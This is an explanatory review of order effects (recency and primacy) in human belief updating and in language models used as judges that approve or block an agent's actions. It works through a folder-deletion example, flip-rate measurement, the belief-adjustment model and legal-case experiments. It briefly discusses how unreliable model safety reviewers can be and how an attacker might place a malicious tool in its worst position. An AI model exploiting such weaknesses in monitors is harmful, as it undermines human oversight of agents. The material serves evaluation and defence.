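# Recency Effects and Other Human-Like Cognitive Biases in Language Models That Make Safety-Related Decisions

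## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the sequence in which the same information arrives. For example, a company might let a software agent tidy its servers and have a language model check each step before the agent carries it out. The agent proposes to delete a folder, and the model reads two notes about it, a warning that the payroll program opened a file in the folder last week and a reassurance that a full backup exists. The model blocks the deletion when the warning comes last but approves it when the reassurance comes last, even though nothing else has changed.

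A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then tuned to follow instructions. Its context is all the text available to it when it answers, including the instructions, the evidence and any earlier turns of the conversation. Whoever assembles the context has to put one note ahead of the other, and often does so without thinking about it. A model judge is a model that grades, compares, approves or blocks something. In the folder case, its verdict is a safety-related decision because an error can allow harm or block something harmless. Many published measurements of order effects come from lower-stakes tasks, typically ones where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or two summaries. The same definitions apply to the folder case, but the effects may differ in size.

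Order effects are a type of cognitive bias. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models* (2025) that cognitive biases are systematic deviations in human judgment, which typically occur because they simplify a problem and so speed up the decision. Anchoring and framing effects often appear alongside order effects. In anchoring, an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. In a framing effect, people choose differently depending on whether equivalent facts are worded as gains or losses. Researchers also use these terms for patterns in language models' answers, though the causes may have nothing in common with those in people.

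An order effect is called a recency effect when later information gets more weight and a primacy effect when earlier information does. People show both, and the belief-adjustment model, a psychological theory of how opinions shift as evidence comes in, predicts when each occurs. The folder case looks like a recency effect, but one case is far too little evidence to establish that.

### Four findings under one name

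In the literature on language models, "recency" means at least four different things, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

The folder case concerns evidence order, which is the order in which the model sees the facts it has to weigh. The possible answers (block or approve) stay fixed, and only the sequence of facts changes. Recency here means that later evidence has more influence on the model's decision.

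Option order is the sequence in which the answers or candidates appear, and recency here means that the model picks late options more often. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to pick the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. These results may not apply to the order of evidence, because Yin and colleagues distinguish a preference for a position in a list of choices from a model's tendency to favour certain parts of its input whatever they contain. Mina and colleagues looked for recency in small open models by moving the correct answer through every position in multiple-choice science questions, but found only primacy.

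A newness preference is a tendency to favor content that appears more recent, regardless of its position. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked models which of two equally relevant passages answered a search query better. They then gave the preferred passage a publication date in 1980 and the other a date in 2025, kept both in the same places, and asked again. Up to a quarter of the preferences reversed. The four open models in this test date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but the design shows how a date label can cause an effect that a reader might attribute to position.

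When a choice is repeated, the latest outcome can outweigh earlier ones. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) describes an experiment in which models and people chose 100 times between the same two options and saw after every round what each had paid. Two small models from 2024 chose whichever option had just paid better in 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and on how it received the history, compared with 67% for people. The payoffs came from fixed odds, so the last round deserved no special weight, although nobody had told the players that.

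Swapping the order of the two notes about the folder would expose a model that overweights whatever it reads last, but it wouldn't help with a model that favors the note with the newer date.

### When the order ought to matter

A verdict should stay the same when independent facts about one unchanged situation are reordered. For example, "the payroll program used the folder" and "a backup exists" are both true whichever is read first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reversing two summaries cannot change which is better, so a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order. A tester can therefore find errors without knowing the correct verdict.

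That argument fails when the order is itself information. In an incident timeline, a technician who closes a valve after an alarm goes off is responding to it, but one who closes it beforehand may have caused the alarm. A corrected report should outweigh the report it corrects. If an administrator grants access on Monday and revokes it on Tuesday, a model that follows the later message has read the log correctly. A tester who shuffles such material and counts every changed verdict as a bias will penalise models for correct answers.

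Even when two facts are independent, swapping the sentences that state them can change the meaning or produce nonsense if one begins with a word like "however" or "update". A careful tester removes such words. Where timing matters, the tester can write the time into each item ("Monday, 09:00: access granted") and then shuffle the items. This changes only their position in the text, not the order of events, so the verdict should not change.

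Whether order counts as information also depends on the claim someone wants to make. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) explain this for security tests of software agents in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. If the claim is about an agent with a certain set of tools, the order in which the agent sees them should not change the result. If the claim is about a particular deployment that fixes the order, that order is part of what is being tested. When an attacker can choose where a malicious tool appears in the list, the figure to report is the one for the worst position. Similar reasoning applies to the company with the folder. If its software always puts the reassurance last, the relevant error rate is the one for that order, because an average over both orders would not describe the system the company uses.

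### Counting flips

Researchers usually measure an order effect by having the model judge every case in both orders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on model judges, did this with pairs of chatbot answers. It reported how often each judge kept its choice after the swap, and found that most judges tended to favour the first answer. The flip rate is, conversely, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only the order changes.

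In a hypothetical test, a model judges 100 proposed actions, each presented with one warning and one reassurance. It judges each action twice, once with the warning first and once with the reassurance first.

| | Blocks when the warning is last | Approves when the warning is last |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks when the warning is first | 40 | 3 |
| Approves when the warning is first | 12 | 45 |

The decision flips in 15 of the 100 cases, so the flip rate is 15%. In 12 of those cases the decision follows the note that came last, which is the recency pattern, and in the other 3 it follows the note that came first. The signed order effect is 12 − 3, a net recency effect of 9 percentage points. The totals differ by the same amount: the model blocks 52 actions when the warning comes last and 43 when it comes first.

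If the tester reruns the identical inputs and 2 of the 100 decisions change, the rerun baseline is 2%. Language models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times each on the same comparisons at that setting. The share of verdicts that differed between two runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely causes are rounding differences and the way servers batch requests, though Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. The disagreements were concentrated in close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its ten verdicts were not all the same.

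A flip rate of 15% is clearly due in part to order if the baseline is 2%, but much of it could be noise if the baseline is 10%. Judges that approve or block an agent's actions seem to have low baselines. Bounite and Iklassov found disagreement on 0% to 2.8% of pairs of identical presentations. Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate, which would attribute 13 of the 15 points to order when the baseline is 2%, gives only a rough estimate. Bounite and Iklassov give an example in which an outcome has a 50% chance in the first condition and a 60% chance in the second. Two runs disagree half the time whether they come from different conditions or both come from the first, so the comparison misses a real difference of ten points. When the baseline is well above zero, it is safer to run each order many times and compare how often the model blocks.

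A low baseline is no evidence that order is harmless, because a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly while ignoring the content. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both repeatability and order effects in 17 judges, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or cut short where possible. Qwen 3 8B had the best repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but swapping the answers still flipped its verdict on 19% of one set of comparisons and 37% of a harder set. Stronger models flipped much less often, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both sets.

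Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers count order effects differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a 13.6% "flip rate", which is the share of answers that differed from the majority when each question was asked 50 times with the order shuffled at random. This rate mixes order effects with variation between reruns, so it can't be compared with the 15% above. When judges can give a third answer, such as "equal" or "ask a human", researchers must also decide how to count switches to or from it. Zarei and colleagues count full reversals separately from changes between a preference and a tie. This seems right for safety work too, because a switch from "approve" to "ask a human" matters much less than a switch from "approve" to "block".

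### Why sensitivity to order is not yet recency

A flip rate does not show the direction of the flips. If the 15 flips in the example had split 8 to 7, the flip rate would still be 15%, but the net effect would be only one percentage point, which would not be evidence of recency. Even the 12 to 3 split calls for some caution, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time if flips were equally likely to go either way. With only 100 cases, the true net effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percentage points.

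Some real judges flip often but lean little towards either position. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports repeatability, consistency under a swap, and direction separately. On one benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo flipped on a quarter of the pairs, but its direction score was only 0.02 on a scale from −1 (all primacy) to +1 (all recency). Claude 3 Opus flipped on 30% and scored 0.22, a noticeable lean towards the later answer. In data from Norman and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.4-mini flipped on nearly 14% of comparisons with hardly any overall lean. It was also among the least repeatable judges they tested, so part of that 14% is probably random noise, which favours neither position.

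This kind of instability does not show up in totals. A company that tracked only how many actions its model blocked per week would see nothing wrong with an 8 to 7 split, because the changes nearly cancel, but each change still affects the owner of the folder involved.

Even a clear net lean towards the later item may not be caused by recency. Zarei and colleagues had four judges choose between two summaries of a news article. When the article came after the summaries, three of the four judges favoured the second summary, by factors of 3.5 to 4.8. When the article came first, three of the four favoured the first summary, DeepSeek-V3.1 by a factor of 52. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. Testing only one layout would have suggested a recency effect or a primacy effect, depending on the layout. For a judge that approves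 actions, the equivalent check would be to move the policy text or the question as well as the notes.

The signed effect also doesn't show which order is better. Finding that out requires cases with known answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the two verdicts on a flipping pair are opposites, so if one answer is correct, exactly one verdict is correct. In the example, the flipping pairs therefore contain 15 wrong verdicts out of 200 total, which puts the average error rate across the two orders at 7.5% or more, but those errors could fall mostly in either order. Putting the warning last prevented 12 accidents if all 12 recency cases were dangerous actions, but caused 12 pointless refusals if they were all harmless.

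Some flips may not be real errors. Yin and colleagues distinguish breaking a tie, where the model has no real preference and chooses by position, from a distortion, where the model prefers one option but position overrides that preference. Both are more likely when the choice is close, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the flip rate alone.

Counting changed decisions can also miss an order effect. Suppose the model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. If moving the warning to the end raises a score from 55 to 80, the model blocks the action either way, so the flip rate does not include the change. The average change in score would include it, counted as positive if the score moves in the direction the later note supports.

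## How the order of evidence changes human judgment

Psychologists measured order effects in people long before anyone looked for them in language models. Researchers usually give two groups the same facts in different orders, then ask each person how likely it is that, for example, a defendant is guilty or a patient has an infection. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the theory behind much of this work in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, people adjust their current belief as each new piece of evidence arrives, and the size of the adjustment depends on that current belief.

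### The belief-adjustment model

Suppose a human administrator, instead of a language model, reviews the proposal to delete the folder. She rates how sure she is that the deletion is safe, from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe), and starts undecided at 0.5. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, give the theory's main equation as

> Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ is her belief before she reads item k, and Sₖ is her belief afterwards. The term s(xₖ) is the strength of the item as she sees it, R is the reference point she compares it with, and wₖ is an adjustment weight between 0 and 1.

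For a yes-or-no question such as "is this safe?", Hogarth and Einhorn set R to zero and let the strength run from −1 to +1. This is the adding form of the theory. The weight depends on how far the belief can still move:

> wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁ for an item that counts against the claim
>
> wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for an item that supports it

The parameters α and β, also between 0 and 1, describe her sensitivity to bad and good news, respectively. If she is already 90% sure that the deletion is safe, her confidence can fall much further than it can rise, so a warning changes it a lot and a second reassurance hardly at all. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

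In this example, the reassurance has a strength of +0.5 and the warning −0.5, and both sensitivities are 1, as in the version Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) present in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*.

| | After the first note | After the second note |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |
| Warning first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

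In both rows, the last note has more influence on the final belief, and the recency effect is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. With full sensitivity, this effect equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.5 × 0.5), whatever the starting belief. Conflicting items should therefore produce large order effects when they are strong and almost none when they are weak. Two items on the same side produce no order effect, because each moves the belief a fixed share of the remaining distance toward that side.

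Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the administrator would return to 0.5 whichever note she read first. A note that takes a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, and one that takes it from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts them to a third, so the two cancel out. By that standard, she overreacts to the second note.

For estimates of a quantity, Hogarth and Einhorn proposed an averaging form. The reference point is now the current belief, strengths run from 0 to 1, and the equation becomes Sₖ = (1 − wₖ) × Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × s(xₖ). The new belief is between the old belief and the strength of the new item, so a mildly favourable item can lower a belief that was already more favourable. This cannot happen in the adding form.

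### When the theory predicts primacy

The administrator in the example revised her belief after each note, so her response mode was step by step. If she gives only one judgment, at the end of the sequence, she may take the first item as her starting point and adjust once for all the others together:

> Sₖ = s(x₁) + wₖ × [s(x₂, …, xₖ) − R]

When people make one final judgment, the first item sets their belief and the rest share a single partial adjustment. The theory therefore predicts primacy for short, simple tasks, but it still predicts recency for complex ones. As Qiao and Lagnado (2025) explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Hogarth and Einhorn thought that combining many complicated items at the end would strain memory, so people would go back to adjusting their belief after each item and rely on what they had read most recently.

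A long series of evidence favors primacy instead, because people tire and their sensitivity to new items (α and β) falls as the series goes on. In the folder example, the recency effect disappears if sensitivity to the second note drops to two-thirds, and any further drop produces primacy. At a sensitivity of 0.4, the administrator ends at 0.60 if the reassurance comes first and 0.40 if the warning comes first. People don't tire that much between two short notes, but they could over dozens.

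For mixed evidence, meaning some items for the claim and some against, the predictions are as follows.

| Task | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

### Experiments with professionals

Auditors were an early test group because they collect evidence piece by piece and must form an opinion on it. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors and detailed, realistic audit cases. In two experiments, the evidence was all favourable or all unfavourable, and order made no significant difference. The other two used mixed evidence. Auditors who answered step by step showed an order effect in both, but those who answered once at the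 end showed it in only one. The researchers took the results as support for the theory. That seems fair for the step-by-step answers but less so for the answers given once at the end, because the theory predicts some order effect from mixed evidence in every short task.

Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent a short written case to 400 randomly chosen family physicians and received 315 usable replies. The patient was a young woman with pain on urination whose history and physical examination supported a urinary tract infection but whose laboratory results did not. One group read the history and examination first, the other read the laboratory results first, and both estimated the probability of infection at each stage. Both groups' estimates began at about 67%. The final estimate was 59.1% in the group that read the history and examination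 last, compared with 50.9% in the group that read them first (p = 0.03).

The estimates along the way, which Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012) report in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, show the contrast effect at work:

| | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination first | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory results first | 67% | 44% | 59% |

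The laboratory results lowered the estimate by 23 points when they came first and 27 when they came second. The history and examination raised it by 11 points when they came first and 15 when they came second. Each had a larger effect when it followed evidence that had moved the estimate the opposite way. These numbers also allow a rough check of the adding form. If the two strengths are set to reproduce the doctors' first adjustments, the equation predicts final estimates of 51% and 63%. The first is right and the second is 4 points too high. That is good for an equation fitted to only half the data, although this is one case and the figures are group averages.

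The same kind of effect appeared in another experiment with a single final judgment. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, described to family physicians a patient with a passing neurological disturbance, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer. The physicians judged the likelihood of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. They thought the attack less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than at the beginning. This held for more and less experienced physicians, and for both response modes.

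Experience doesn't seem to protect people from order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts report that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals judging ambiguous cases, while the client's preferred answer did not. Inexperienced professionals were affected by the client's preference but not by the order.

An air-defence officer deciding whether to fire may be the nearest human equivalent of a model that approves or blocks an action. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) tested officers of the US Patriot missile system in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order in which officers received the same information changed how they identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

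Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, tested whether practice removes the recency effect. In a US Navy simulator, 40 undergraduates judged whether unknown planes approaching a ship were friendly or hostile. For each plane, the student checked whether it was on a commercial air route and how it answered a radio warning, made a judgment, and then learned whether it was correct. Each student did this 50 times, always with the two checks in the same order. Planes that were off the route but identified themselves as commercial were equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Students who received the radio reply last called these planes friendly more often than students who received the route information last. Students still showed recency in a questionnaire after the 50 rounds. The feedback may have had little chance to help, because students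 who saw only one order during training could not notice that order was changing their answers.

### Mock juries and the single final verdict

Legal experiments have found both primacy and recency effects. Qiao and Lagnado cite three studies from the 1980s in which the side that went first had the advantage, and a larger number, from 1959 onwards, in which later evidence had more influence. They suspected that response mode explained some of the disagreement, and tested both modes on one case.

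The participants were 159 members of the public, a reasonable sample for a question about juries. They read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman wrongly convicted of murdering her two infant sons. It included four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Participants who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Order also affected their verdicts. When participants instead judged each side's evidence as a block, order had no significant effect on either probability or verdict.

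In a second experiment, 93 people received the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. The gap between the orders shrank to about 5 points (60.7% against 55.4%) and was no longer statistically significant. The recency effect here seems to depend on people judging the late evidence item by item. The 5-point gap could still be real, since a study of 93 people would often fail to detect a difference that small.

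Chapman and colleagues found recency and took it as evidence against Hogarth and Einhorn's theory, which they said predicts primacy for a single judgment at the end of a sequence. Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect and also took this as evidence against the theory, arguing that a legal case is complex and should produce recency. If a medical vignette is complex too, the doctors' result fits the theory. Without an independent measure of complexity, the end-of-sequence predictions are hard to test, and the step-by-step prediction of recency has much better support. The "end-of-sequence" group in the legal study also judged twice, once after each side, so Hogarth and Einhorn could have expected recency even if each block counted as one simple item.

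### Rival explanations

Contrast explains why a person who has just heard good news reacts strongly to bad news. It predicts that recency should grow as conflicting items become more extreme, and Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) found this in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. The effect persisted despite training meant to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence. But the researchers also found that the size of the recency effect depended on the distance between two items even when both pointed the same way, which the adding form rules out.

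Discounting earlier beliefs would account for this. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes people who combine evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires but give too little weight to what they believed before the latest item. Suppose the administrator carries forward only 80% of her current belief, measured in log odds. Her two notes should cancel, but they leave her with a probability of about 0.45 if the warning comes last and 0.55 if the reassurance does. Under this rule, the gap in log odds between the two orders depends on the difference between the items, even when both point the same way, so a strong reassurance followed by a weak one leaves her less confident than the reverse. The averaging form would give a similar pattern. The earlier null results from auditors with consistent evidence don't settle the matter, because items of similar strength would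 produce an effect too small to notice.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews experimental evidence that people underweight both their earlier beliefs and new information. Underweighting earlier beliefs creates a recency effect, while underweighting new information by a constant amount makes people too cautious but doesn't create an order effect.

Memory is a simpler explanation, and it probably accounts for some of the effect of order in long cases, but it fits the mock-jury results poorly. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* notes that people remember the first and last items in a series better than those in the middle, so a judgment from memory could favour either end. But judging only after a whole block of evidence should tax memory more than judging each piece as it arrives, and recency appeared only in the piece-by-piece group.

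White and colleagues also found direct evidence that giving a judgment changes the next one. They varied only whether people rated the first of two items. In four experiments with an opinion survey, covering 868 people and 84 organisations, rating the first item made the rating of a contrasting second item more extreme. Everyone saw the items in the same order, so memory of the order cannot explain the difference. Step-by-step questioning may therefore produce some of the recency that it measures.

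Fading attention is the main explanation of primacy in long series. It's difficult to separate from anchoring on the first item, because asking for a judgment after every item both keeps people attentive and gives them a new starting point. If primacy disappears under these conditions, either account could explain it. A better test would keep people attentive another way, such as by having them copy out each item, and ask for only one judgment.

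Early information can also change the meaning of what follows. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes a well-known example in which people judge someone more favourably when good traits come before bad ones than when the order is reversed. A reader who has formed a good impression may take "stubborn" to mean principled. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, applies a version of this idea to Patriot officers. Primacy results if an officer can explain away the latest information, and recency results otherwise. An officer who believes that a plane is friendly might attribute a sudden turn to bad weather, but could hardly do that with a missile launch. This account is more specific than the belief-adjustment model about which facts should matter, but it can fit any result unless someone decides in advance what counts as explainable.

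According to the story model, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed for jurors, people who give one verdict at the end fit the evidence into a causal account of what happened, and the coherence of that account matters more than which side spoke last. That would explain why Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect when participants judged whole blocks. Order can still matter, since Pennington and Hastie found that evidence arranged as a story influenced jurors differently from evidence arranged by legal issue. Jurors may also start forming the story early. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite research in which final verdicts tended to match jurors' initial opinions.

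Part of what looks like an order effect may be a reasonable inference about the source. Barnett and colleagues had people judge whether a set of sticks averaged more than five inches. One contestant earned money for persuading them that it did, another for persuading them that it didn't, and each showed one stick. In the first of two samples, participants who expected contestants to lead with their strongest evidence treated a six-inch stick from the "longer" side as evidence against that side, because a contestant with a nine-inch stick would have shown it. Their average rating was 37.5 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The adding form can't produce this drop because its reference point is zero, but a higher reference point can. These participants' ratings also showed recency after the second stick.

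Trueblood and Busemeyer's more radical account borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, without suggesting that the brain is a quantum computer. In this account, considering one piece of evidence changes the perspective from which a person judges the next. Two changes of perspective can give different results in a different order, as two rotations of an object can. They tested the account on mock-jury data from 291 people, with strong and weak cases for each side presented in both orders, and it fitted better than two older theories with the same number of parameters. The better fit shows that the equations describe the judgments well, but not that people actually switch perspectives. Testing that would require an experiment that changes the perspective while keeping the evidence and its order the same.

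## How models weigh the same evidence in a different order

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of how evidence order affects people and language models. The study gave two OpenAI models six criminal cases that Polish lawyers and lay people had already judged, and varied the order of the evidence in the same way for the models as for the people. People and both models rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. This recency effect was at least as large in the older model, GPT-4o, as in people, but much smaller in GPT-5.2.

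Rating guilt and approving an action are different tasks with a similar form. In both, the model reads evidence for and against one claim, gives one judgment, and can err in either direction. Scoring the danger of deleting the folder from 1 to 10 would be much the same task as rating guilt.

### Six cases in two orders

Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) report the human data in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*. They recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, and gave each a booklet of six shortened real cases. Each case began with the charge, followed by one part that pointed to guilt and one that pointed to innocence. After reading both parts, participants rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Everyone read the incriminating part first in three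 cases and last in the other three. In half of their cases, they also gave a rating between the two parts.

Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of the same cases to GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version). They ran 720 trials per model, to match the 715 final ratings they had from people. Each trial was a new conversation with a randomly drawn case, order and rating condition. In the single-rating condition, the model read the whole case and answered with only a number. In the double-rating condition, it rated guilt after the first part, then read the second part in the same conversation and rated guilt again.

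The table gives the average final ratings. The recency effect is the rating with the incriminating part last minus the rating with it first.

| | Ratings | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
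| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

With one rating, GPT-4o's recency effect was about one and a half times as large as people's, and GPT-5.2's was about a quarter as large as people's. With two ratings, GPT-4o's effect was the same size as people's, and GPT-5.2's was about a third as large.

If a company blocked every action scored above 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, changing the order of the evidence would move GPT-4o's average across that threshold with two ratings. With one rating, the average would stay below the threshold in either order. The study reports ratings but no decisions to block or allow, so it doesn't show how often a change in order would change the decision.

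The figure of 0.23 for GPT-5.2 is rough, with a standard error of about 0.25, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The program drew cases at random, so each average comes from a slightly different mix of cases, and the cases differed from one another far more than the two orders did. Bessis and colleagues also ran an analysis that holds the case constant, which removes most of this noise, and it showed a clear recency effect for GPT-5.2 across the two rating conditions together (p < 0.001). There is good evidence, then, that GPT-5.2 has a recency effect and that it is smaller than GPT-4o's, but how small it is with a single rating is less certain.

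Random variation in the models' answers does not explain the results. The researchers ran the experiment at the default temperature of 1, then repeated it at 0.2, where answers vary much less. The averages for each combination of case, order and rating condition hardly changed, with correlations between the two temperatures of 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2.

### How good a yardstick the human data are

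The human average combines groups that may differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recency effect was 0.21 for lay people, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. GPT-4o's effect, averaged over the two rating conditions and converted to the same scale, is roughly 0.17, between those of the lay people and the judges. GPT-5.2's is about 0.05, below all four groups. The differences between the human groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.073), but with only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Legal training may therefore reduce the effect, though the data don't show that it removes it.

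Participants read the booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the two parts in the intended order. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the task with supervised psychology students and found the same order effect. A more serious limitation is that they chose the cases with order effects in mind. Each case splits neatly into two opposing halves, which real case files rarely do, and the absolute size of the effects may not be typical of criminal cases. This matters less when comparing people with models, because both read the same material. However, people judged all six cases from one booklet and could compare them, whereas the models saw each case alone.

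Other legal experiments give a better idea of how often order changes a verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all with at least one dissent among the original judges. Some models wrote arguments for the two sides and others acted as judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the model judges' rulings.

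Those rates are high partly because the researchers wanted hard cases, where order can most easily change the decision. The reversal also changes the order of the parties the judge has to choose between, so the flips may reflect option order as well as evidence order. A safety reviewer would probably flip less often on routine requests. But the requests that a company sends to a second reviewer are often difficult, and the appeal cases may be a fair guide to those.

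### What a rating in the middle changes

The intermediate rating affected people and GPT-4o differently. The next table shows how much it changed the final rating.

| | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

The extra rating made people more confident of innocence when the exonerating part came last, and more confident of guilt when the incriminating part did. White and colleagues found the same pattern when people rated pairs of contrasting items. The extra rating raised GPT-4o's final guilt ratings in both orders. It raised GPT-5.2's ratings when the incriminating part came last and barely changed them when the exonerating part did.

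These figures show two separate effects. The first is a general shift, measured as the average of the two columns, which was close to zero for people, +0.99 for GPT-4o and +0.15 for GPT-5.2. The second is that the gap between the orders widened, by 0.93 points for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. When Bessis and colleagues analysed all three groups together, the general shift differed significantly between them, but the widening did not. The intermediate rating therefore seems to strengthen recency in the models too. GPT-4o differed from the other groups in that being asked about guilt twice also made it more inclined to find guilt.

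The two effects need different remedies. If a company asks its reviewing model for a preliminary danger score halfway through a log, and the model behaves like GPT-4o, the company could cancel the recency effect by judging each case in both orders and averaging the results. The scores would still be about a point higher than without the preliminary question, so the model would block more harmless actions.

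It is unclear why GPT-4o behaved this way. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its own earlier rating, which remained in the conversation. That would explain why the final rating rose when the incriminating part came first, since the first rating was presumably high. But when the exonerating part came first, the first rating was presumably low, and anchoring on it should have pulled the final rating down, yet the final rating rose by 1.27. Contrast, the mechanism in the belief-adjustment model, fits the rise when the incriminating part came last but predicts a fall when it came first.

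A neutral question in the middle of the case, with no mention of guilt, would help separate these explanations. If the final ratings still rose, the cause would be the interruption or the extra answer; otherwise, it would have to be the judgment of guilt. Bessis and colleagues proposed this control but did not run it.

In the human data, cases with more amplification tended to have larger order effects, with a correlation of 0.84. Wojciechowski and colleagues treat this as a preliminary sign of a common cause. However, there are only six cases. Both measures also use the same final ratings from the double-rating condition, so some correlation would appear even if the two effects were unrelated. When the researchers measured the order effect over both rating conditions, the correlation was weaker and no longer significant.

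Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (2026), also compared asking the question during the evidence with asking it only at the end. Across many models, they found that timing affected models and people in opposite ways. This is hard to reconcile with the criminal cases, where an earlier question increased recency in both models, just as it did in people. One possible reason is that a single rating between two long blocks is a weak version of step-by-step judgment. Another is that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 may be exceptions.

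Because of this disagreement, a company cannot assume that a remedy from psychology will work for a model. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, people showed recency only when they judged evidence piece by piece, so a court would do well to let jurors hear each side out before asking what they think. To find out whether the same advice holds for a model, the company would have to try both methods on its own cases, asking for a judgment after each piece of evidence and asking only at the end.

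People's piece-by-piece judgments in that experiment also agreed fairly well with Bayes' rule when the researchers applied it to each person's own estimates of the evidence's strength. Order may therefore have changed how strong a piece of evidence seemed more than how people combined it with their earlier beliefs. A tester could check for this in a model by asking how likely each fact would be if the action were safe and if it were dangerous, and seeing whether the answers change with the order.

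### The last item is also the one next to the question

In the criminal cases, the part that came last was also the part directly before the question. Bessis and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two, and suggest adding filler text. If the effect comes from being near the question, putting the question at the top of the context might turn recency into primacy, much as moving the article did for the judges of summaries in Zarei and colleagues' experiment, but moving the question will not help if the effect comes from being last in the sequence.

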